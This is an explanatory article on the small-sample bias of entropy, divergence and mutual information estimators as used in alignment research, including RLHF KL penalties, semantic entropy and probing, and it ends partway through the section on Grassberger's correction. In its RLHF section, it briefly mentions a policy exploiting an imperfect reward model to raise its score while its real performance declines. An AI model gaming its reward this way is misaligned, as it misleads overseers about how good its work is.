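# Small-sample bias in the entropy, divergence and mutual information estimates used in alignment research

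## What is being estimated, and from what

Entropy, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and mutual information are quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, use these quantities to limit how much training changes a language model, flag answers the model has probably made up, check whether training has narrowed the range of its outputs, and find out what its internal states encode.

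Entropy, divergence and mutual information are functions of probabilities, but researchers often have only samples, such as ten answers to a question, a few hundred labelled texts, or one batch of outputs from a training run. An estimate from so few samples can err in a predictable direction, and repeating the measurement at the same sample size does not reveal the error. How serious the error is depends largely on whether the researcher can see the model's probabilities as well as its outputs.

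### The quantities

Take a variable with K possible outcomes, where outcome x has probability p(x). K is the alphabet size. The entropy of the distribution is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K outcomes are equally likely. Ince, Panzeri and Schultz (2015), in *Summary of Information Theoretic Quantities*, use the example of a die under a cup. Its six equally likely faces have an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If someone looks and reports that the number is even, three faces remain possible and the entropy falls to 1.58 bits, so the report provides exactly 1 bit of information.

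For the remaining quantities it helps to have two models, each of which answers a certain question with "yes" or "no". The reference model, fixed before training, answers "yes" half the time. The policy, the model in training, now answers "yes" three quarters of the time. Training has lowered the entropy of the answer from 1 bit to 0.81 bits. The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

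D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log₂(p/q) over outcomes generated by p. From policy to reference, it is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or 0.19 bits. In the other direction it is 0.21 bits, so a KL value is hard to interpret without its direction. RLHF, the training method described below, normally uses the divergence from policy to reference, which is averaged over the policy's outputs and called reverse KL. KL divergence is never negative, and it is infinite if p can produce an outcome that q gives zero probability.

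Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

In the example, the midpoint distribution assigns "yes" a probability of 5/8, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.049 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, reached when the two distributions share no outcomes.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another:

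I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. The face of the die and its parity share 1 bit. Mutual information equals the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the one that would hold if the variables were independent, so independent variables share none. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a special case of mutual information, as Ince and colleagues show. If a fair coin decides which of the two models answers, the answer carries 0.049 bits about which model it was. An estimator that overestimates mutual information therefore also overestimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of outputs.

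### Estimators and their errors

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the standard vocabulary. An estimator's bias is its average value over repeated samples minus the true value, and its variance is the spread of its estimates around that average. Its mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. An estimator is consistent if it converges on the true value as the sample grows.

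The simplest estimator, called the plug-in estimator, puts observed frequencies into the formula in place of probabilities. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the plug-in entropy is that of the distribution 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, or 1.30 bits. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) shows that the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average for every distribution except one with a single certain outcome. For two tosses of a fair coin, the estimate is 0 bits if the tosses agree and 1 bit if they differ. Each case is equally likely, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit. The plug-in estimate of mutual information is usually too high, and *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the error as of order 1/n for n samples.

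A small variance is not evidence of a small bias. Paninski simulated a uniform distribution over 500 outcomes, whose true entropy is 8.97 bits. The plug-in estimate from ten samples cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so repeated estimates are close to one another but all more than 5 bits too low. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) note in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* that the bias in estimates from neural recordings is often as large as the information being studied, and that averaging over many similar neurons does not remove it. Likewise, the average of entropy estimates for a thousand prompts, each based on ten answers, still has the bias of a ten-answer estimate.

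The plug-in estimator is consistent when the alphabet is fixed, so its error approaches zero as the number of samples grows. This guarantee doesn't hold in the undersampled regime, where the number of samples is comparable to the alphabet size K or smaller. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) reports that the estimator's worst-case error in this regime stays above a fixed level even as the number of samples and K grow together. Free-form text falls well within this regime unless the researcher first sorts it into a few categories.

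Removing bias can increase variance enough to make an estimate less accurate overall. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) compares several KL estimates on small artificial distributions. At small sample sizes, a biased estimate that squares the log-ratio has a lower mean squared error than the plain unbiased one. A biased estimate can also support a sound conclusion. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the association between nouns and the adjectives that modify them, replacing the plug-in estimator with a better one. They found that the plug-in estimator had overstated the strength of the association. Normalized mutual information fell from 20% to 11% for Italian and from 45% to 35% for Arabic, but the association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

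### RLHF, semantic entropy and probing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward outputs that people prefer. People compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy with billions of parameters can quickly find shortcuts that raise its score while its real performance declines, as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) explains. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximizes

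average reward − β × D(policy‖reference)

where the reference is typically the model as it stood before this training and β sets the price of drifting from it. The penalty also helps the model to stay fluent. Researchers report the same divergence as a measure of how far training has moved a model.

Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty about what to answer, as opposed to how to phrase it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question, grouped answers that entail each other, and computed the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A high value suggests that the model is confabulating, meaning that it gives wrong answers that change with the random seed.

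Researchers use probing to study what a model's internal states encode. They collect hidden states, the vectors the network computes on the way to its output, and train a small classifier to predict some property from them. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, used a logistic regression as a baseline to predict from the final hidden state whether the model answered correctly. If a classifier predicts well on new data, the states carry information about the property, and some researchers express the result as mutual information.

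### Three kinds of access

Schulman (2020) notes in *Approximating KL Divergence* that how one can compute a KL divergence depends on what access one has to the two distributions. The same is true of entropy, mutual information and other divergences, and three kinds of access cover most alignment research.

**(a) Outcome counts only.** A commercial provider may return only text. GPT-4 did not expose output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so for that model they used a discrete version of semantic entropy, which needs only the number of answers with each meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that this is the plug-in estimator applied to meanings.

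The classical plug-in bias belongs to this case. It arises because the researcher must apply a curved function, the logarithm, to uncertain frequencies. No formula applied to a fixed number of samples removes the bias for every distribution, because the expected value of any such formula is a polynomial in the outcome probabilities, and entropy is not a polynomial. *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number* (2014) gives estimators with exactly zero bias for researchers who can keep sampling as long as necessary, but nobody can know in advance how many samples these estimators will need.

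Researchers who have a model's weights may still need to estimate distributions from examples. The weights give the probability of the next token (the word or word-piece that the model emits), but not the joint distribution of, say, a hidden state and the topic of the text. Counting examples can work well if the variables are discrete and the examples plentiful. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), samples so far outnumber outcomes that the plug-in estimate has very little finite-sample error. Raw hidden states hardly ever repeat, so a probe uses a trained classifier instead of counting. The classifier outputs approximate probabilities, and their errors depend on how well it has learned.

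**(b) Samples with their log-probabilities under both models.** This is the usual position in RLHF, where the developer runs both the policy and the reference. The developer can't compute the KL divergence exactly, because it is a sum over every possible string. But the divergence is also the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the policy's outputs, and the developer can calculate the log-ratio of each sampled output exactly. The mean of these values is an unbiased estimate at any sample size, even one. The number of strings that never appeared makes no difference, because the developer doesn't have to estimate any frequencies. Averaging −log p(x) over the samples gives an unbiased estimate of the entropy of the policy's strings in the same way.

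The sampled estimate is correct on average but has high variance. In the yes/no example, a sampled "yes" contributes +0.58 bits and a "no" contributes −1 bit. Weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, these average to the correct 0.19 bits. But a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.69 bits, more than three times the true value, and getting the standard deviation down to a tenth of the true value requires averaging about 1,300 draws. A quarter of single-draw estimates are negative, although KL divergence never is. Schulman's formulas k1, k2 and k3 handle the trade-off between bias and variance differently.

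PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the k3 estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were drawn from the distribution whose log-probabilities the formula uses for the sampler. Training runs often violate this condition slightly by reusing outputs from an earlier version of the policy. Collecting more of these outputs will not remove the resulting bias unless the developer reweights them.

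Log-probabilities help less with semantic entropy because a model assigns probabilities to strings, while the probability of a meaning is a sum over all the strings that express it, most of which never appear in the sample. The standard estimator, as McCabe and colleagues describe it, adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers for each meaning and divides by the total for all sampled answers. It assigns zero probability to any meaning missing from the sample, as an estimate based on counts would.

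**(c) The full next-token distribution at each sampled position.** A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it emits one. With both models' distributions, the developer can sum over the whole vocabulary instead of relying on the one token the policy chose. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists this sum beside k1, k2 and k3 as the exact option, which involves no sampling.

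The calculated divergence is exact for one token in a given context. The divergence between whole outputs also depends on which contexts the policy tends to generate, and the developer still has to sample those. Suppose the yes/no models each produce a second token, and their distributions for it are identical after "yes" but 1 bit apart after "no". The second position then contributes 0 bits in three quarters of the samples and 1 bit in the remaining quarter. Both values are exact and they average to the correct 0.25 bits, but no single sample gives that average.

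In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) proved that summing these per-token divergences over sampled outputs gives an unbiased estimate that is never negative and never has higher variance than averaging log-ratios. They tested it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 outputs per prompt. Estimates from both methods averaged 6.76. With one output per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for log-ratios and 0.11 for per-token sums, roughly the reduction that doubling the number of samples would give. Both methods require the same order of computation, because generating the text already requires the full distributions.

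The table groups the main uses by access. It includes diversity metrics, which measure how varied a model's outputs are, and studies that use mutual information to look for coordination among language-model agents.

| Use | Quantity | Access | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty from log-ratios of sampled tokens | Reverse KL | (b) | Variance; bias if the samples come from an older policy and nobody reweights them |
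| KL penalty from full-vocabulary sums (Amini and colleagues) | Reverse KL | (c) | Variance from the sampled contexts |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Entropy over meanings | (a) | Plug-in bias, downward |
| Standard semantic entropy | Entropy over meanings | (b) for strings, close to (a) for meanings | Meanings missing from the sample |
| Diversity metrics based on categories of output | Entropy | (a) | Plug-in bias, downward |
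| Probing | Mutual information between hidden state and label | (a), with a classifier in place of counts | Fit of the classifier; too few labelled examples |
| Mutual information between discrete internal variables | Mutual information | (a) | Plug-in bias, usually upward; small when samples far outnumber outcomes |
| Coordination between agents | Mutual information and related measures | (a) | Plug-in bias, usually upward for mutual information |

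## Why counting outcomes underestimates entropy and overestimates information

Observed frequencies are correct on average, however small the sample. If an answer has probability 0.3, its share of the sample averages 0.3 over repeated samples. The plug-in bias arises when the researcher puts those frequencies into the entropy formula.

### Why the estimate is too low

Entropy is a sum of terms f(p) = −p log p, one for each outcome. The graph of f is an arch that rises from zero at p = 0 to a peak near p = 0.37, then returns to zero at p = 1. The function is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph runs below the graph. The average of f at two different values of p is therefore lower than f at their average. Jensen's inequality extends this to any concave function f and random quantity Z, so the average of f(Z) is at most f of the average of Z.

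Arora and colleagues use the inequality to prove the bias in a few lines. Let p̂(x) be the share of the N samples that gave outcome x, and let E stand for the average over repeated samples. Since E[p̂(x)] = p(x),

E[f(p̂(x))] ≤ f(E[p̂(x)]) = f(p(x))

Summing over the outcomes gives E[H(p̂)] ≤ H(p). The two sides are equal only if the frequencies never vary, which requires one outcome to be certain. The arch also explains why two tosses in the earlier coin example gave half the true entropy on average. Half of all samples have a frequency of 0 or 1, where the arch's height is zero.

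### The size of the loss

To find how large the bias is, split the plug-in estimate into two parts:

H(p̂) = −Σ p̂(x) log p(x) − D(p̂‖p)

The first part averages exactly H(p), because p̂ averages p. The whole bias is therefore −E[D(p̂‖p)], the average KL divergence from the sample's frequencies to the true probabilities, with a minus sign. When the frequencies are close to the probabilities, that divergence is approximately

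D(p̂‖p) ≈ Σ [p̂(x) − p(x)]² / 2p(x)

The squared deviation in the numerator averages p(x)(1 − p(x))/N, the variance of a frequency. Each outcome therefore contributes (1 − p(x))/2N, and the K contributions add up to

bias of plug-in entropy ≈ −(K − 1)/2N nats

A rare outcome adds about as much to this total as a common one, so the approximate bias depends on the number of outcomes, K, and not on how likely each one is. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) shows the shortfall growing with K in samples from uniform distributions.

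Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers to a question and a researcher samples it ten times. The true entropy is log 10, or 2.303 nats. A typical sample contains only six or seven of the ten answers, and the plug-in estimate averages about 1.77 nats. That is 0.53 nats too low, while the formula predicts a bias of 9/20, or 0.45. Most of the difference comes from the next term in the expansion, which Zhang (2013), in *Asymptotic Normality of Entropy Estimators*, gives as (1 − Σ 1/p(x))/12N². This term is −0.08 here, and the two terms together match the actual bias to within a thousandth of a nat.

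The second term contains 1/p(x), so the approximation fails for rare outcomes. Paninski proved that the first-order formula becomes accurate when even the rarest outcome has an expected count that grows without limit. Outcomes too rare to appear in most samples violate this condition. With ten samples, the formula predicts that an outcome of probability 0.001 lowers the entropy estimate by 0.05 nats on average, but the actual reduction is about 0.005. If a model has a million possible answers, the formula predicts that an estimate from ten samples will be 50,000 nats too low, although the entropy cannot exceed 13.8. Paninski also proved that, at any sample size, the average underestimate is at most log(1 + (K − 1)/N). This limit is 0.64 nats in the example with ten answers and 11.5 nats with a million.

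### Mutual information

Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), so its bias combines three entropy biases. Let X have Kx values and Y have Ky, and suppose every combination can occur. The joint entropy H(X,Y) then has KxKy outcomes and by far the largest loss. Because the formula subtracts it, the loss raises the result:

[(KxKy − 1) − (Kx − 1) − (Ky − 1)] / 2N = (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / 2N

Suppose a researcher sorts 500 texts into ten topics and records which of ten states a network is in for each text. If topic and state are unrelated, their true mutual information is zero, but the formula predicts an average estimate of 81/1000, or about 0.08 nats (0.12 bits). Mutual information is the overall entropy of the states minus their average entropy within a topic. Each topic has about 50 texts, so the estimate of the within-topic entropy is too low by 9/100, or 0.09 nats. The estimate of the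 overall entropy uses all 500 texts and is too low by only 0.009 nats. The difference between these two errors, 0.081 nats, appears as mutual information.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they estimate how much a neuron's activity reveals about a stimulus. *Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* describes a neuron that fires at random whatever the stimulus. In a small number of trials, its responses to different stimuli will differ by chance, and these differences can be mistaken for information. The true information is zero, and *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* points out that the estimate can't fall below zero, so any error is an overestimate.

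When the variables are independent, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) degrees of freedom, a classical result restated in *Non parametric estimation of joint, Renyi-Stallis entropies and mutual information* (2019). The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, which gives the same bias as before. In the 10-by-10 example, the standard deviation is about 0.013 nats, and one estimate in twenty exceeds 0.103. An estimate of 0.10 nats from such a table is therefore weak evidence that topic and state are related. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* checks the approximation on two-by-two tables, where the predicted mean is 1, and reports a simulated mean of 1.05 with 50 samples.

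The plug-in estimate of mutual information can also be biased downward. Paninski notes that the usual claim that the bias is always upward assumes that all combinations of X and Y can occur. If X and Y always match, only K combinations are possible and the mutual information equals the entropy of X, so the plug-in estimate is too low by (K − 1)/2N. Researchers often can't tell which combinations are impossible. *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits* notes that a cell of the table may be empty because its probability is zero or because the sample was too small to fill it.

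### Divergence between two samples

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a combination of entropies, H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where m is the midpoint of p and q. Take two samples of size n from the same distribution, so that the true divergence is zero. Each separate entropy loses (K − 1)/2n. The midpoint entropy rests on all 2n observations and loses only (K − 1)/4n. The two samples therefore appear to be

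(K − 1)/2n − (K − 1)/4n = (K − 1)/4n

nats apart. The mutual information formula gives the same answer for a table with two rows and 2n observations, since the divergence is the information that an outcome carries about which sample it came from. Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, derived approximations for its mean, variance and distribution in random sequences.

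Suppose a researcher asks a model a survey question with ten options 50 times before training and 50 times afterwards, and training does not change the probability of any answer. The expected divergence between the two sets of answers is still about 9/200, or 0.045 nats (0.065 bits), which is more than the 0.049 bits between the yes/no models of the previous section. For a yes/no question with the same sample sizes, the expected spurious divergence is only 0.005 nats. By the chi-squared approximation, a divergence below about 0.085 nats on the ten-option question would not be significant at the 5% level.

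A real divergence of 0.045 nats would be substantial. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari et al., 2026) calculates how many samples are enough to identify which of two known distributions produced them. At 0.045 nats, 67 answers would be enough to keep the error rate below 5%. The two distributions in the survey example are identical, so no number of answers would help.

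The bias shrinks as the distributions become more different. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, express it in terms of the number of distinct outcomes in each sample and in the two combined. Their expression falls to zero when the distributions have no outcomes in common. Small samples therefore inflate the estimated difference between similar sources but leave it almost unchanged for very different ones.

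Gerlach and colleagues focused mainly on word frequencies, for which the bias falls more slowly than 1/N. A longer text keeps introducing new words, so the number of outcomes in the formula rises with the sample size. For one simulated distribution of this kind, the bias is inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data. For two samples of about 100,000 words from the same source, the expected divergence was about 0.1 with realistic word frequencies and about 0.001 with a distribution that has few rare outcomes, on a scale where 1 means no shared words. Even in yearly collections of around a billion words from Google's database of digitized books, sampling bias accounted for about 10% of the measured divergence.

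Plug-in KL divergence is much worse, because it can be infinite even when both samples come from the same distribution. Its formula contains log[p̂(x)/q̂(x)], which is infinite if x appears in the first sample but not in the second. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, then in 24% of comparisons between two sets of 50 answers, it will appear in the first set but not the second. Any chance of such a miss makes the average of the estimate infinite, so no finite correction can remove the bias. Researchers often add a small amount to every count to keep the result finite, but the result then depends on that amount. An outcome with a frequency of 0.04 in the first sample contributes about 0.06 nats if it is assigned a probability of 0.01 in the second, and about 0.42 nats if it is assigned one in a million. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information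 Flows* (2013) notes that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, which makes it possible to attempt a bias correction.

### The ceiling at log N

The plug-in entropy estimate from N samples is highest when all the samples differ. Each observed outcome then has a frequency of 1/N, so the estimate is log N, or 2.303 nats for ten samples. A model with 1,000 equally likely answers has an entropy of 6.9 nats and a model with a million has 13.8, but ten samples from either will usually contain no repeats. The estimates average 2.296 nats for the first model and 2.303 for the second, so they differ by less than 0.01 nats although the true entropies differ by 6.9.

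The same effect can push information estimates to their maximum. If no value of X repeats in the data, as with raw hidden states or long strings of text, each value occurs with exactly one value of Y. The estimated entropy of Y given X is then zero, so the plug-in mutual information equals the estimated entropy of Y, even if X and Y are independent. Two samples of long free-form answers may also have no string in common. Their plug-in Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 1 bit, the largest possible value, even if the same model wrote both.

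### Comparisons between sources

Researchers often want the difference in entropy between two sources, such as a model before and after training. With samples of equal size, the biases approximately cancel if the sources have the same number of outcomes and the samples are large. Otherwise, the estimate is too low by a larger amount for the source with more outcomes. That source usually has the higher entropy, so the estimated difference is usually too small. The table gives average plug-in estimates, in nats, for two sources with equally likely outcomes.

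| Samples from each source | 10 outcomes | 100 outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.769 | 2.241 | 0.472 |
| 100 | 2.257 | 4.036 | 1.779 |
| 1,000 | 2.298 | 4.555 | 2.257 |
| True value | 2.303 | 4.605 | 2.303 |

With ten samples from each source, the estimated entropy gap is only about one fifth of the true gap. If a study finds a small difference in entropy from a few samples per prompt, the true difference may therefore be large.

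Counting usually shrinks the gap between two sources' entropies, but it can also widen it, because the size of the underestimate depends on the number of outcomes and not directly on the entropy. Suppose one source gives the same answer half the time and otherwise picks from 100 equally likely alternatives, while another picks from 25 equally likely answers. Their entropies are 3.00 and 3.22 nats. Counting underestimates the first source's entropy by more because that source has many rare answers, so with 200 samples from each, the gap grows from 0.22 to about 0.45 nats.

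Unequal sample sizes can create a gap between entropy estimates when the true entropies are equal. In the table, the estimate for the source with ten outcomes averages 1.769 nats from ten samples and 2.257 from a hundred, a difference of almost half a nat. Unequal sizes can even reverse the order of two sources. The source with 100 outcomes, sampled ten times, appears slightly less varied than the source with ten outcomes, sampled a hundred times.

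Smaller samples inflate estimates of mutual information more. *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits* compares how much information neurons carried about choices in two kinds of trial. There were fewer trials of one kind, and the paper had to control for this difference, which would otherwise have raised the estimate for the smaller group.

With some measures, unequal sample sizes affect the result however large the samples are. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) studied the Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of two texts' combined vocabulary that they do not share. A longer text contains more distinct words, so two texts of different lengths have a minimum distance that depends only on the ratio of their lengths, even if the same process generated both. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was more robust to unequal lengths. With the shorter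 text fixed at 10,000 words, how well it identified whether two books had the same author, subject or period hardly changed as the other text became longer.

### When the samples grow in proportion to the outcomes

For a fixed number of outcomes, every additional sample reduces the average bias. Paninski showed that this reassurance fails if the researcher uses a larger sample to make finer distinctions, so that N and K grow together. The bias then settles at a constant. For equally likely outcomes and c samples per outcome, the constant is

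log c − E[log(1 + Z)]

where Z is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean c. At one sample per outcome this is −0.57 nats, at two it is −0.28, and at ten about −0.05. A thousand samples from a thousand outcomes and a million samples from a million outcomes both lose about 0.57 nats.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which outcome has which, so the plug-in estimate depends only on the histogram of counts sorted from largest to smallest. If the true distribution is flat and there are as many samples as outcomes, about 37% of outcomes never appear, 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% more often. As N and K grow together, these proportions become more stable, but the counts don't become more equal. The sorted histogram therefore converges on an uneven shape, and the plug-in estimate converges on the entropy of that shape. Paninski proved that the bias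 also persists under the two most common corrections, Miller–Madow and the jackknife, although some other estimators can work with fewer samples than outcomes.

Standard confidence intervals don't show the bias, because they measure only how much the estimate varies between samples, which is very little. With a thousand samples from a thousand equally likely outcomes, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.02 nats but is on average 0.57 nats too low. A 95% interval extends only about 0.04 nats to either side of the estimate, so it almost never contains the true entropy. Error bars obtained by resampling the data have the same flaw.

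Bias can remain the larger part of the error long after samples outnumber outcomes. By Paninski's rule of thumb for the worst case, it dominates until the number of samples, N, reaches about K²/(log K)², where K is the number of outcomes. That is roughly 470 samples for 100 outcomes and 21,000 for 1,000. Paninski concluded that bias had probably contaminated earlier neuroscience studies with about as many samples as outcomes, or fewer, even where the researchers had applied a correction. Paninski recommends widening any confidence interval by a term for the bias and reporting both N and K, though K is usually unknown for free-form answers.

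## Corrections for mild undersampling: Miller–Madow, Panzeri–Treves, Grassberger and shuffling

The psychologist George Miller published the basic correction for plug-in bias in 1955. Neuroscientists did much of the later work, because their experiments combine few trials with many possible responses. Golomb and colleagues describe a typical experiment, in which researchers present each of several stimuli to an animal a set number of times, record a neuron's response, and estimate the mutual information between stimulus and response. Eight neurons that can each fire or stay silent have 2⁸ = 256 joint responses, but a recording session may allow only about a hundred presentations of each stimulus.

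Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, say that many neurophysiologists avoided measuring information because it seemed to need so much data. The bias also made it harder to answer one of the field's main questions, whether neurons convey information through the number of their spikes (electrical pulses) or through the timing. Timing allows many more distinct responses than counting, so the bias inflates its plug-in estimate more. Ince and colleagues warn that timing can therefore seem important even when it isn't.

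The corrections below work best when the sample size is at least about the number of possible outcomes. Chao–Shen and NSB, the estimators in the next section, are designed for samples that miss much of the distribution.

### Miller–Madow

The Miller–Madow estimator adds the first-order bias back to the plug-in estimate:

H(MM) = H(plug-in) + (K̂ − 1)/2N

The Miller–Madow correction needs only the counts and K̂, an estimate of the number of possible outcomes. Arora and colleagues write the formula with the true number, K, which researchers seldom know. Paninski instead uses the number of distinct outcomes in the sample.

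Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to a question and sorts them by meaning into six groups, with counts 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The plug-in entropy is 1.609 nats. Miller–Madow adds 5/20, which gives 1.859.

The correction is usually too small because the sample contains fewer distinct outcomes than are possible. In the earlier example of ten equally likely answers sampled ten times, the plug-in estimate is 0.533 nats too low on average. The sample contains 6.5 distinct answers on average, so the average correction is 5.5/20, or 0.276 nats, which is about half the bias. A researcher who knew that there were ten possible answers would add 0.45 nats, leaving a bias of only 0.08 nats. But counting every listed option makes the correction too large when some of them never occur.

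Miller–Madow also assumes independent samples, which holds for separate answers to the same prompt but not for consecutive tokens in a text. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral, 2024) derives an extra bias term for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. For example, if a sequence has two equally common symbols and each symbol repeats the previous one 90% of the time, the plug-in entropy is too low by 4.5/N nats by the paper's formula, and Miller–Madow restores only 0.5/N.

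### The jackknife and extrapolation

A researcher can also estimate the bias from the way the plug-in estimate changes with sample size, without knowing how many outcomes are possible. If the bias is c/N for some constant c, then N samples give an average of H + c/N and N − 1 samples give H + c/(N − 1). Multiplying the first by N and the second by N − 1, then subtracting, leaves exactly H. The jackknife applies this to a single data set. The researcher leaves out each sample in turn, averages the N resulting plug-in estimates, and computes

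H(jackknife) = N × H(plug-in) − (N − 1) × average leave-one-out estimate

In the ten-answer table, leaving out one of the four matching answers gives 1.677 nats, leaving out one of the pair gives 1.581, and leaving out a singleton gives 1.427. The average, weighted by the number of answers of each kind, is 1.558. The jackknife estimate is 10 × 1.609 − 9 × 1.558, or 2.074 nats. This adds nine times the difference between the full-sample estimate and the leave-one-out average, 0.052 nats, to the full-sample estimate, so it also multiplies any chance error in that difference by nine.

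Quadratic extrapolation uses larger changes in sample size and allows for a second term in the bias. Ince and colleagues describe the procedure for mutual information. The researcher computes the plug-in estimate on all the data, on two halves and on four quarters, seven calculations in all. Averaging the halves and the quarters gives three values, I(N), I(N/2) and I(N/4), and the researcher fits the curve

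I(N) = I(true) + a/N + b/N²

Solving for the true value gives [8 × I(N) − 6 × I(N/2) + I(N/4)]/3. The method assumes that the curve holds even for a quarter of the data, where undersampling is worst. Ten answers are too few to divide into useful quarters, but a straight-line version uses only halves. The plug-in entropy averages 1.232 nats over all ways of choosing five of the ten answers, so the extrapolated value is 2 × 1.609 − 1.232 = 1.986 nats.

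The choice of extrapolation curve matters for small samples. A term such as a/N goes to infinity as N approaches zero, while a plug-in estimate of mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* reports that extrapolation with an unbounded curve was strongly biased for short recordings and for neurons that fired rarely, and that a curve with a finite limit was consistently more accurate.

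### Panzeri–Treves: how many responses are possible?

Panzeri and Treves kept the formula for the bias but estimated the number of possible outcomes more carefully. For S stimuli and N trials in total, they give the first-order bias of mutual information as

[Σ R(s) − R − (S − 1)] / 2N nats

where R(s) is the number of responses that can occur with stimulus s, R is the number that can occur at all, and the sum runs over the stimuli. If every response can occur with every stimulus, this reduces to the (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1)/2N of the previous section. In that section's example of 500 texts, ten topics and ten network states, the bias was 0.081 nats. If only three of the ten states can occur within each topic, the sum is 30 and the bias is (30 − 10 − 9)/1000, or 0.011 nats. Correcting for all ten states would subtract seven times too much.

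Counting only the responses that occurred can give too low a number, because more trials might have produced others. Panzeri and Treves therefore estimate R(s), the number of possible responses to each stimulus, by trying every value from the observed number up to R. For each value, they use Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to all the responses, with lower ones for those not yet seen, and calculate how many distinct responses the available trials should produce. They keep the value for which this expected number is closest to the observed one.

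The ten-answer table illustrates a simplified version that treats all answers as equally likely. Ten draws from eight equally likely answers produce 5.9 distinct answers on average, close to the six in the table. Using eight instead of six in the Miller–Madow formula raises the correction from 0.25 to 0.35 nats and the estimate to 1.96 nats. If the probabilities are unequal, the true number of possible answers is probably larger than eight.

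The Bayesian step relies on a crude assumption about the probabilities, as Panzeri and Treves acknowledge. They argue that the method works anyway because the assumption affects only the correction. They simulated a neuron's responses to 16 stimuli and sorted them into 16 bins, many of which were empty for a given stimulus. The uncorrected estimate needed 256 trials per stimulus to reduce its bias to the few per cent of information lost by binning. With their correction, about 16 trials were enough. When the correction counted only the occupied bins, or all 16, it was not much better than no correction.

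The method still depends on an expansion in powers of 1/N. With very few trials, the later terms become so large that adding them makes the estimate worse. Panzeri and Treves advise using about as many response bins as trials per stimulus, and at least as many trials per stimulus as there are stimuli.

### Grassberger's digamma correction

Entropy can be written as ln N − (1/N) Σ z ln z, where z is an outcome's expected count. The plug-in estimator uses the observed count n in place of z, but n ln n is higher on average than z ln z. In *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*, Peter Grassberger (2008) replaced ln n with a function φ(n) designed so that n φ(n) averages almost exactly z ln z.

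The digamma function ψ comes close. For whole numbers, ψ(n) = −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is slightly less than ln n. The resulting estimator is

H(digamma) = ψ(N) − (1/N) Σ n ψ(n)

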